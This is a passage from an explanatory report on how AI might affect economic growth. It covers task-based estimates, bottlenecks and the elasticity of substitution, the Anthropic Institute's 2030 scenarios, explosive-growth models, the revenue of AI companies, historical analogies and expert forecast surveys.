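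0.40 × 0.50 × 0.36 × 0.535 = 0.039

The gain is 3.9 percent over ten years, or about 0.4 percentage points a year. This is almost six times Acemoglu's estimate, even without the doubtful 60 percent exposure or any improvement in the savings since the early experiments.

### New products and faster research

Like other task models, Acemoglu's and Arnon's leave out new products and new tasks. Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could raise productivity more than all the savings on existing tasks, but he doubts that AI companies are trying to create them.

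Acemoglu also argues that some new products would raise GDP and make people worse off. In an experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, college students valued a month of TikTok or Instagram at $53 on average while their friends kept using it. But they would have paid $19 on average for everyone they knew, including themselves, to stop. Acemoglu applied the ratio of these two amounts to advertising, social media and cybersecurity, which make up about 2 percent of US GDP. If AI created that much harmful activity, GDP would rise by 2 percent while people lost the equivalent of 0.72 percent of GDP. He calls the calculation very speculative, and it probably overstates the harm, since much online advertising is for things people are searching for.

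Faster research is the other large omission. Acemoglu leaves it out because he thinks AI is unlikely to transform science within ten years. Aghion and Bunel leave it out because they can't quantify it, and they say their estimate could be too low as a result. They give the example of GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that has proposed a huge number of new materials. Someone still has to make and test each material before a company can use it, so finding candidates faster doesn't speed up the whole process by the same amount.

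## Bottlenecks, large price falls and forecasts of double-digit growth

Hulten's theorem multiplies the saving on each task by that task's present share of spending. That share changes little when the task gets 10 percent cheaper, but it can change greatly when the task gets a hundred times cheaper. Much of the difference between forecasts of slightly faster growth and forecasts of double-digit growth comes from assumptions about how these shares will change and how soon companies will automate the remaining tasks.

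### How a task's share changes as it gets cheaper

The change depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use the standard formula:

new share = initial share × (relative cost)^(1−σ)

The relative cost is the task's new cost divided by P, the new price index for everything the economy produces. Both start at 1, and

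P = (sum over all tasks of initial share × new cost^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

Suppose a group of tasks takes 20 percent of spending, its cost falls a hundredfold, and no other cost changes. With σ at 0.5, P is (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.01^0.5)² = 0.82² = 0.67. The group's share of spending falls to 0.2 × (0.01 / 0.67)^0.5, or about 2.4 percent. Since P has fallen to 0.67, the same labour and capital can produce 49 percent more.

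| After a hundredfold cost fall | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's share of spending (20% before) | 2.4% | 20% | 96% |
| Output of the whole economy | 1.49 times | 2.5 times | 21 times |
| Output if the group became free | 1.56 times | no limit | no limit |

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one, the tasks are complements. People want somewhat more of the cheap tasks, but they still need the other tasks, which take as much work as before. Most spending therefore goes to the other tasks, and making the cheap ones free would add little more output. When σ is above one, people substitute the cheap tasks for the others, and the cheap tasks come to make up most of the economy.

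A simple Hulten sum can understate or overstate the gain. A forecaster who enters the hundredfold fall as a 99 percent saving gets a gain of 20 percent, less than half the true gain at σ = 0.5. Economists often add up changes in natural logarithms, which gives 0.2 × ln(100) = 0.92, or 2.5 times the original output, a result that is correct only if the group's share stays at 20 percent. Hulten's theorem holds for each small cost cut if the forecaster updates the share every time. Initially, cutting the group's cost by 10 percent raises output by about 2 percent. After the hundredfold fall, another 10 percent cut raises it by only 0.24 percent.

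As machines made food much cheaper, agriculture's share of GDP shrank towards zero. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with slow productivity growth take up a growing share of an economy's spending, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) and conclude that growth depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

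The value of σ for the tasks AI will affect is uncertain. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which goes back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, but they acknowledge that other estimates range from below one to above one. The table shows how much the results depend on this choice.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues use these formulas in a model of the US economy up to 2030. They published it through the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, but state that the views are their own. Anthropic has an interest in high expectations of AI, and the model's starting estimate of how much work AI affects is based partly on data on the use of Claude. But the scenarios cover a wide range, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them.

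In the middle scenario, "substantial change", the first-order gain in TFP is

0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

Labour earns 60 percent of income. AI affects 30 percent of the work people do, and companies use it for 40 percent of that work. Where they use it, the natural logarithm of cost falls by 0.45, which means the work gets 36 percent cheaper.

The exact gain is slightly smaller, at 0.029, because the cheaper tasks lose some of their share of spending. Work done with AI starts at 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 7.2 percent of spending, so P is (0.928 + 0.072 × e^(−0.225))² = 0.971, and the natural logarithm of 1/0.971 is 0.029. The correction is small because the cost falls by 36 percent, far less than a hundredfold.

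Yet GDP in this scenario is 8.3 percent higher than it would be without AI. Most of the difference comes from extra capital. When companies automate tasks, they need machines to do what people did before. This raises demand for capital, so its owners can charge 4.6 percent more for its use. Under the model's assumptions, the capital stock grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent increase in this price, so the country ends up with about 14 percent more capital. Capital earns 40 percent of income, so this adds about 5.4 percent to GDP. With the 3.2 percent from TFP, the first-order total is 8.6 percent, close to the exact 8.3 percent.

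If capital only kept pace with output, as Acemoglu assumes, the same TFP gain would raise GDP by 5.4 percent. The model's figure is higher because automation also raises the amount of capital used per dollar of output.

A 14 percent increase in capital is about $16 trillion of additional equipment and buildings by 2030, at the model's ratio of capital to yearly output. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a stronger response of capital than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They justify this by pointing out that much of the capital is computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two. With no extra capital, their first-order formulas would give a GDP gain of only 3.2 percent, and average wages would be about 8 percent lower than without AI. With unlimited capital at today's return, the GDP gain would be about 10 percent.

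| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost fall when AI is used | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| First-order TFP gain | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth per year in 2030 | under 2.5% | about 4% | 15% |
| Labour's share of income (60% before) | 59% | 56% | 45% |

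In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, nearly all of it without human involvement. The 15 percent growth rate applies to a period when companies are rapidly adopting AI, and the model does not extend beyond that period. Assuming the same rate for a decade would be a mistake, because AI in this model affects only cognitive work, and growth from adoption ends once AI does all of that work.

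Two features of the extreme scenario are hard to believe. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of work and that companies used it for 10 percent of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. In the scenario, the share of all work done with AI reaches 30 percent in three and a half years, which means more than doubling every year. The scenario also needs about $65 trillion of extra capital, roughly twice what the country would produce in a year without AI.

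In other respects the model may be too cautious. It leaves out rapid progress in robotics. Research gets a larger budget as GDP grows, but its discoveries don't improve AI or automate more tasks. The assumed savings already include any self-improvement of AI. As a result, faster research adds almost nothing by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI. Korinek and colleagues call such effects "likely a lower bound".

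The model also leaves out recessions, financial crises, and falls in consumer demand when people lose their jobs, all of which could reduce growth. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, economists who reviewed a draft disagreed about where the model was most wrong. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, some thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data, and more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

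### What explosive growth requires

Growth theory doesn't rule out rates far above 15 percent. Aghion and colleagues start with a simple model from 1998 by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which σ is one. Output per worker then grows in the long run at

g / (1 − α)

where g is the growth rate of technology and α is the share of tasks that machines do. If g is 1 percent, growth is 1.5 percent a year when machines do a third of the tasks and 10 percent when they do nine-tenths. The denominator approaches zero as automation approaches completion, so growth has no upper limit. Machines are products of the economy, so when they do more of the work, extra output pays for more machines, which produce more output. Workers can't multiply in this way.

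This model predicts that growth should have accelerated as industries automated, but US growth was fairly steady through the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues therefore set σ below one. In one simulation, companies automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Almost every task is eventually automated, yet growth stays at about 2 percent a year and workers earn about two-thirds of income, because spending keeps shifting to the few tasks that people still do.

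Growth can take off in such a model if machines take over every task, or take over tasks quickly enough for capital's share of income to approach 100 percent. Output is then proportional to capital, and the growth rate is

investment share × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose an economy invests 20 percent of its output and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year. If each dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year, the economy grows by 3 percent a year. To grow by 30 percent, it would need $1.75 of output from each dollar of capital, more than four times as much. So full automation isn't enough for very fast growth unless the machines are also cheap and productive, or people invest far more.

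Better technology can supply that increase. If AI also does the research, discoveries raise output, and more output pays for more AI to make further discoveries, so growth can keep accelerating. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) summarises the 2017 paper as concluding that explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

Models based on computing power reach high growth rates sooner because they treat AI as a workforce that companies can expand by buying chips. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give three reasons to expect rapid growth from such a workforce: output is no longer limited by a fixed number of people, the AI workforce can grow much faster than a human population, and automating many tasks in a short time produces a large jump in output.

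In Epoch AI's GATE model, investment buys computing power, which automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* reports that under the default settings, growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires AI to automate 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Epoch AI expected the model to predict explosive growth but was surprised by how quickly that growth arrived and how robust the result was.

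Partial automation can have a large effect on output. Suppose AI takes over 30 percent of the economy's work at almost no cost, and the people who did that work become equally productive in other tasks. With σ = 0.5, output rises by a factor of (1 / 0.7)², or about two. If this takes four years, the economy grows by 20 percent a year. If it takes twenty, the same automation adds 3.6 percent a year. Bottlenecks limit the total rise in output, but the growth rate during the transition depends on how fast automation happens.

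In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh present a model that can produce either fast or ordinary growth. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that advancing technology automates increasingly complex ones. If the complexity of human work has a limit, machines eventually do all of it. Labour then no longer holds back output, but wages collapse. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, people keep working and their wages can keep rising. Data on how AI performs today's tasks can't show which case applies, because the outcome depends on the hardest tasks.

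### The weak-link argument

Jones and Tonetti argue that the tasks machines can't yet do, which they call weak links, will make any acceleration slow. They first ask what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP. If nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 percent. For all cognitive work, the paper assumes a share of one third of GDP and a σ of 0.3. The formula then gives a gain of 19 percent, although the paper reports 18 percent.

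This calculation holds the output of every other task fixed, so it assumes that workers replaced by AI produce nothing elsewhere. If the third of the economy's resources that AI frees were equally productive in the remaining tasks, the output of those tasks would rise by half and the total gain would be about 78 percent. Moving so many people would take years of retraining and a lot of new equipment, so the lower figure is closer to the immediate effect, while 78 percent is closer to what might happen later.

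Jones and Tonetti then use seven decades of US data to estimate how quickly automation might raise growth. They find that in private business, the productivity of machines at their tasks has grown 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people at theirs. They also find that most past growth came from automating more tasks. If companies had automated nothing new after 1950, TFP would have grown at least 87 percent less since then.

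No official statistics record which tasks companies automated each year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT for estimates, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the gap of 3.6 points could be as small as 0.1.

In a simulation based on this history, better ideas lead to more automation, which leads to more ideas. But growth rises only from 2 to 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. In a second simulation by Jones and Tonetti, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people do. Growth then passes 6 percent in 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people.

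The second simulation begins with growth of 4.2 percent a year, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are probably too early. But it still produces nearly 10 percent growth with strong bottlenecks, so the weak-link argument alone doesn't rule out double-digit growth within a few decades. Growth is slow in the first simulation because it combines bottlenecks with the historical pace of automation.

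Charles Jones co-wrote this paper, the 2017 paper with Aghion and the Anthropic Institute paper, so the three are not independent support for the importance of bottlenecks. In a separate paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones notes that computers can invert a matrix (a standard calculation on a table of numbers) extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will accelerate only after companies have automated the vast majority of weak links.

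Economists have begun to measure such bottlenecks in software development. According to MIT Sloan's article *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI had increased coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads.

We would expect these figures if writing code were only part of a developer's job. Suppose developers spend 36 percent of their time writing code and the rest on work such as deciding what to build, reviewing code and testing. If AI makes writing code 2.8 times as fast, each release takes 77 percent as long as before, so developers can produce 30 percent more releases. This is only an illustration, because the 2.8 comes from the largest increase in activity that the study found, 180 percent, and the extra code may be less useful. The bottleneck could shrink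 if AI learns to do more of the review and testing.

The downloads suggest that demand is limited. If people don't use the additional software, even 30 percent overstates the benefit. A forecaster who assumed that useful software increased as much as coding did would overestimate AI's effect by a factor of six or more.

### Five assumptions and a bet

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They are economists who expect AI's abilities to keep growing very fast, and they accept that a standard textbook model can produce explosive growth. Their objection is that such models depend on five assumptions, all of which would have to hold:

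1. Companies automate work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what companies automate, rather than on goods that still need human contact, scarce physical inputs or people who can handle messy jobs.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and companies invest enough to produce it.
4. Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy much of the economic value.
5. AI automates research and development, so technology improves explosively.

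The second assumption raises the complementarity problem again, because if σ is below one, spending shifts away from automated goods as they get cheaper.

Moll and Imas consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a much more reasonable baseline, though they don't present it as a forecast and stress that the uncertainty is enormous. They recommend thinking first about how rich a country might be at some future date, then working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, more than twice the recent US rate. An economy that grows by 16.6 percent a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

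This exercise is a useful check, but it can bias the answer towards what is familiar. An economy ten times the size of today's may be possible even though few people can picture one. The reasons for doubting the five assumptions matter more than this exercise.

Some of the assumptions are also stricter than necessary. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent with σ at 0.5 and almost no contribution from faster research. A short period of double-digit growth therefore doesn't require the fifth assumption and requires the second only in part. The scenario does require very fast adoption and huge investment, the first and third assumptions. Sustaining such growth for decades would be much harder without automated research.

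Moll has bet money on his view. He and Andrew Ho have staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen, on terms given in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because growth is measured from that earlier peak, a rebound from a recession does not count.

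At these odds, the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. MacAskill's side could therefore think explosive growth is unlikely and still consider the bet worthwhile. The bet's 15 percent threshold is also higher than the 10 percent in the essay. If growth reached 12 percent in 2032, Moll would win his bet even though the essay's main claim would be wrong.

### The case for faster growth

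Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation. They concluded that none decisively rules it out, and that AI that can broadly replace human labour could plausibly make growth about ten times faster. This is a claim about what could happen, so it is compatible with Moll and Imas's view that the necessary conditions are unlikely to hold soon.

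Output can grow rapidly for a long time despite a permanent bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which people always have to do 5 percent of tasks, such as running a kindergarten class or rewiring a renovated building. By their formula, infinite productivity in the other 95 percent would multiply output by 3.6 if σ is 0.3 and by 20 if σ is 0.5. If this happened over ten years, growth would average 14 percent a year with the lower σ and 35 percent with the higher. It would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks. Someone who expects almost complete automation by 2040 can therefore accept the weak-link model and still predict double-digit growth.

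The blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) takes roughly this position. It finds much of Jones's reasoning sensible but forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes.

Another objection is to using past automation to forecast the effects of AI. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* points out that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is particularly "AI", and that a growth economist would have recognised its basic parts ten years ago. The post accepts the model as a measure of past automation but argues that it is unlikely to change optimists' minds. Earlier machines each replaced people in a limited set of tasks, and companies needed new inventions to automate the next set. If one AI system can learn most of the remaining tasks, the past pace of automation is a poor guide. Jones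 and Tonetti's computer-based simulation partly addresses this objection, but it still assumes that the whole economy will follow the pattern of an earlier technology.

In *The Great Inflection*, a debate published in Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu points out that double-digit growth has occurred many times in countries catching up with richer ones. These cases show that an economy can build factories, move workers between industries and find buyers for its output while growing by more than 10 percent a year. But those countries could adopt technology that others had invented, whereas an economy at the frontier has to develop its own, so their experience doesn't show that AI will invent things quickly enough to sustain such growth.

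## Estimating AI's growth effect from aggregates and past technologies

Task models require an estimate of how much work AI will take over and how soon. Some forecasters avoid that estimate by extrapolating from something they can measure, such as the effect of an earlier technology or the revenue of AI companies, or by asking experts to estimate AI's total effect on growth.

### Analogies with electricity and computers

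Aghion and Bunel's historical estimate is that AI would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. They made two comparisons, each subtracting the growth rate before an earlier technology spread from the rate while it was spreading, and assumed that AI would cause the same speed-up.

| Labour productivity growth per year | Before | During | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
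| Electricity in Europe | 1.8% (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–32) | 1.4% (1933–38) | 1.3 points |
| Digital technology in the US | 1.4% (1984–95) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 1.0% (2008–17) | 0.8 points |

Both waves lasted twelve years. Over that time, an extra 0.8 percentage points of annual growth makes output per hour 10 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and an extra 1.3 points makes it 17 percent higher.

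The result depends heavily on which years and countries the forecaster compares. Aghion and Bunel left out 1914 to 1920 to exclude the First World War and reconstruction. But France and Belgium were still rebuilding in the early 1920s, and European companies were catching up with American production methods. Electricity therefore probably doesn't account for all of the 1.3 points.

They also used European data for electricity and American data for digital technology. If they had used European data for both, the digital analogy would have given a negative number. In *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States*, van Ark, O'Mahony and Timmer (2008) found that productivity growth in fifteen European Union countries fell from 2.4 percent a year in 1973–95 to 1.5 percent in 1995–2006. Europeans could buy the same computers as Americans, so the technology alone didn't determine the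 gain.

Even in the United States, computers may not account for all of the speed-up in growth in the late 1990s. Oliner and Sichel attributed two-thirds of it to information technology, which would be about 0.5 of the 0.8 percentage points. But if growth from other sources was already slowing, computers contributed more than the full 0.8 points.

It is also unclear which baseline growth rate the boost should be added to. Earlier technologies, including earlier kinds of AI, helped to produce today's growth trend. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) warn that generative AI may be no more important than the earlier innovations already reflected in that trend. If so, AI might only keep growth from falling below it.

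The timing is just as uncertain. Aghion and Bunel put the delay between the invention of electricity and its productivity gains at about thirty years. Early electric factories kept the layout of older mills, where one central shaft drove all the machines. From the 1910s, smaller motors let factory owners power each machine separately and rearrange the machines, which led to the assembly line.

If the thirty years start in the 1990s, when machine learning began to displace rule-based AI, the boost comes in the 2020s. If they start in 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, it comes in the late 2040s. The history of electricity explains why there was a delay, but we can't use it to determine which year to count from.

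Aghion and Bunel give one reason why AI might add less to growth than computers did. They argue that the largest technology companies helped raise productivity growth at first, but then became so dominant that they discouraged new competitors. The same companies already control much of the data and computing power that AI needs, so they could keep competitors out from the start.

An analogy accounts for prices and elasticities only implicitly. The 0.8 points already reflect how far the price of computing fell and how much more of it people bought. Using the same figure for AI assumes that the fall in AI's price and buyers' response to it will have the same combined effect. The price of a given level of AI ability has been falling much faster than the price of computing did, but the method has no step for taking that into account.

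### Temporary and lasting effects

Baily and colleagues ask which kind of invention AI resembles. The light bulb made workplaces more productive as it spread, but once every workplace had it, growth returned to its old rate. The electric dynamo had a longer effect because it kept improving and led to further innovations, such as new factory layouts, which then spread. The compound microscope made research more productive, which can raise growth for much longer.

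If AI is like the light bulb, a boost to productivity growth of 0.8 percentage points a year ends after about twelve years, with output per hour 10 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. If a second wave of related inventions follows immediately with the same effect, output per hour is 21 percent higher after 24 years. The two forecasts are identical for the first twelve years, so early productivity data couldn't show which is right.

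Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI has the features of both the dynamo and the microscope. Their best evidence is that the technology keeps improving. For example, the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024.

In mid-2025, the evidence on adoption was weaker and depended on what surveys asked. About 9 percent of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. In a McKinsey survey, 72 percent of firms used it in at least one business function, but most respondents were large companies.

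Baily and colleagues had even less evidence about AI's effect on research. An early version of their paper cited a study in which AI greatly sped up the discovery of materials, but the study author's university later questioned whether the study was genuine. The paper therefore gives a reason to expect a lasting effect but does not estimate its size.

### Extrapolating the revenue of AI companies

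Revenue is easier to measure than productivity. Anthropic's stock market filing shows revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (reported in Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 percent from the previous quarter to $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). That was almost three times its revenue a year earlier (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*).

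Together, the two companies earned $27 billion in the quarter, or $108 billion at a yearly rate, which was about 5.7 times as much as a year before. A simple extrapolation gives the time until revenue reaches a tenth of world GDP:

years = ln(0.1 × Y / R) / ln(G / 1.05)

Y is world GDP, taken here as about $120 trillion. R is annualized revenue, and G is the factor by which revenue grows each year. The 1.05 accounts for nominal world GDP growing 5 percent a year.

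| Revenue extended | Starting revenue, yearly rate | Growth per year | Date of reaching a tenth of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, third quarter | $40 billion | 3-fold | early 2032 |
| Anthropic, third quarter | $68 billion | 12.3-fold | autumn 2028 |
| Both, third quarter | $108 billion | 5.7-fold | mid-2029 |
| Both, at October's pace | $131 billion | 2.6-fold | late 2031 |

These forecasts contradict each other, because Anthropic alone can't pass the threshold before the two companies combined. Extrapolating from the companies' total gives OpenAI's slower growth more weight than extrapolating each company separately and then adding the results.

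The last row uses run-rate revenue, which converts recent sales into a yearly figure. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees from the latest 28 days by 13 and its monthly subscription fees by 12. The total was $81 billion at the end of October, up from about $71 billion a month earlier by Ehsan's calculation.

OpenAI's run rate is less certain. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports no growth in the two months after September, while Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion in late September. The two reports may define revenue differently. The table uses $50 billion, which is closer to the third-quarter result.

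Growth in Anthropic's run rate has already slowed. The run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), and reached $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026), which is growth of about 39 percent a month. From late May to the end of October, it grew by about 11 or 12 percent a month. The comparison with a year earlier doesn't show this slowdown because it includes the rapid growth of the spring. Anthropic warns investors that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

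Several limits make a further slowdown unavoidable. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year, roughly matching the growth in its revenue. Two more years at that pace would bring the number to almost 1.9 million, and few organisations can spend that much on AI. Workers receive roughly half of world income, so if AI companies' revenue reached a tenth of world GDP, it would equal about a fifth of what all the world's workers earn.

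Computing power also limits revenue growth. According to the Epoch AI figures cited earlier, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. For revenue to keep growing 5.7-fold a year, revenue per unit of computing power would have to rise about tenfold by mid-2029, unless the two companies obtained a much larger share of the world's chips.

Where revenue levels off depends on how quickly growth slows. Suppose the growth rate, measured in logarithms, halves every year. Revenue would then grow 2.4-fold in the next year, 55 percent in the second and 24 percent in the third, and would level off at about $620 billion, or about half a percent of today's world GDP. As with the S-curves for mobile phones, we can't tell from today's revenue figures which forecast is better.

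### Why AI revenue is not AI's contribution to output

AI revenue can be higher or lower than the economic gain from AI, so revenue equal to a tenth of world GDP wouldn't mean that AI had made the world 10 percent richer. Suppose a company pays $1 million for AI to do work that used to cost $3 million. It saves $2 million, which is twice the revenue. If the work used to cost $1.05 million, the company saves only $50,000, a twentieth of the revenue. Revenue also leaves out consumer surplus, including the value people get from using AI for free.

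Revenue can also overstate output because GDP counts only each company's value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other companies. AI companies spend much of their revenue on computing power, so adding up the sales of AI laboratories, cloud companies and chip makers would count some money three times.

Accounting methods also affect the totals. Futurum Group argues that Anthropic's figures look larger than some competitors' because it reports gross revenue, which counts everything the customer pays, including any part a reseller keeps. Some demand may be circular. Amazon and Alphabet invest in Anthropic, which spends some of the money on their cloud services. Ehsan notes it is hard to tell how much cloud demand would exist without those investments.

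Extending a revenue trend accounts for price and elasticity only implicitly. If quality-adjusted prices keep falling by 71 percent a year, as Zhang and Zhang estimated, revenue can grow 5.7-fold in a year only if the quantity of AI purchased grows about twentyfold. OpenAI's revenue grew strongly in the third quarter despite what The Straits Times calls "aggressive price cuts", but better models and customers won from competitors may explain much of that growth.

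### Extrapolating thousands of years of growth

Extrapolating a much longer trend gives a forecast of faster growth. World output has grown by a few percent a year for most people's lifetimes, but over thousands of years its growth has accelerated enormously.

Economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes world output over two million years as a sequence of periods with steady growth. The hunting economy doubled about every 224,000 years and the farming economy about every 900 years. Today's industrial economy doubles roughly every 15 to 20 years.

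If another such period begins and growth speeds up by as much as in the earlier transitions, the economy might double in weeks or months. Dividing industry's doubling time of 15 years by 250, the approximate speed-up from hunting to farming, gives about three weeks. Dividing it by 60, the speed-up from farming to industry, gives three months. In Hanson's fitted curve, industry had a shorter doubling time of about six years, so he suggested that the next doubling time might be days. He considered the evidence for this weak because he had only two transitions to learn from.

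David Roodman, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), instead assumed that growth accelerates continuously. He fitted a model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. Without its random shocks and some smaller terms, the model is

growth rate = s × Y^B

Y is world output, and s and B are constants. The growth rate is constant if B is zero, but if B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, and output becomes infinite after 1 / (B × g) years, where g is today's growth rate.

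Suppose B is 0.5 and the economy now grows by 3 percent a year. After 33 years, output is four times as large and grows by 6 percent a year. After 60 years, it is a hundred times as large and grows by 30 percent a year. Less than seven years later, the formula gives infinite output. With constant growth of 3 percent, output would be only about six times as large after 60 years.

Roodman's full model put the median date of this explosion at 2047. He did not think output could really become infinite, and when he added natural resources to the model, the explosion turned into a collapse. He saw the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over long periods, rather than a prediction of endless acceleration.

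The 2047 date also conflicts with recent growth. With B at 0.5, the simplified formula gives an explosion in 2047 only if growth in 2019 was about 7 percent a year, more than twice the actual rate. World growth has slowed since the 1960s, whereas the model would have predicted further acceleration.

One explanation is that the old cause of acceleration has stopped working. For most of history, better technology let more people survive, and more people produced more ideas. People in richer countries now have fewer children, so extra output no longer leads to a larger population. AI that does research could restart the acceleration, as in the growth models described earlier, but the historical data can't show whether or when AI will be good enough at research to do so.

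The early data are also poor. Historians have no direct measurements of output in 5000 BCE, so they combine rough population estimates with assumptions about income. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that such data can't establish whether growth accelerated smoothly or jumped a few times. If growth jumped a few times, that history would give little reason to expect another jump by 2047.

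Neither model includes prices, but Hanson estimated how readily one kind of production replaced another. He found that farming replaced hunting, while industry complemented farming. Roodman's formula doesn't use an elasticity of substitution, so it can't show whether bottlenecks would slow growth, as they do in the weak-link models.

### Testing whether an acceleration has begun

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, who constructed the price index for light, worked out what signs should appear if computers and AI were about to cause explosive growth. He then checked US data for them.

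One group of tests concerns demand. If people readily replace other goods with information products, these products' share of spending should rise as they get cheaper. The other tests concern production. If machines are replacing workers throughout the economy, capital should earn a growing share of income, companies should use more capital per dollar of output, and productivity growth should speed up.

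Capital's share of income had risen, as the theory predicted, but most of the tests were negative. Productivity growth, for example, had slowed. Nordhaus concluded that an acceleration was not near.

His data predate generative AI, so the tests need repeating. Korinek and McKelvey's estimates suggest that the demand test may now be met, since nominal GDP in the AI sector rose sixfold between 2023 and 2025 while prices fell steeply. But spending on light also rose as its price fell during the nineteenth century, and later declined. We can't tell from a few years of rising spending whether demand will remain highly elastic or whether this is only the early growth of a new product.

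Nordhaus's method is the most informative use of aggregate data because it explicitly accounts for prices and the elasticity of substitution. His tests could detect growing automation before GDP growth reaches double digits. They would work less well if AI capabilities improved suddenly, because the economic data would change only after the acceleration had started.

### What economists and AI experts expect

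Forecasters can ask many experts to weigh all the trends rather than choose one themselves. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the US public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average.

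Respondents forecast US growth overall and under three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate 47 percent and the rapid 14 percent.

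The table shows the median forecasts of yearly GDP growth.

| | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

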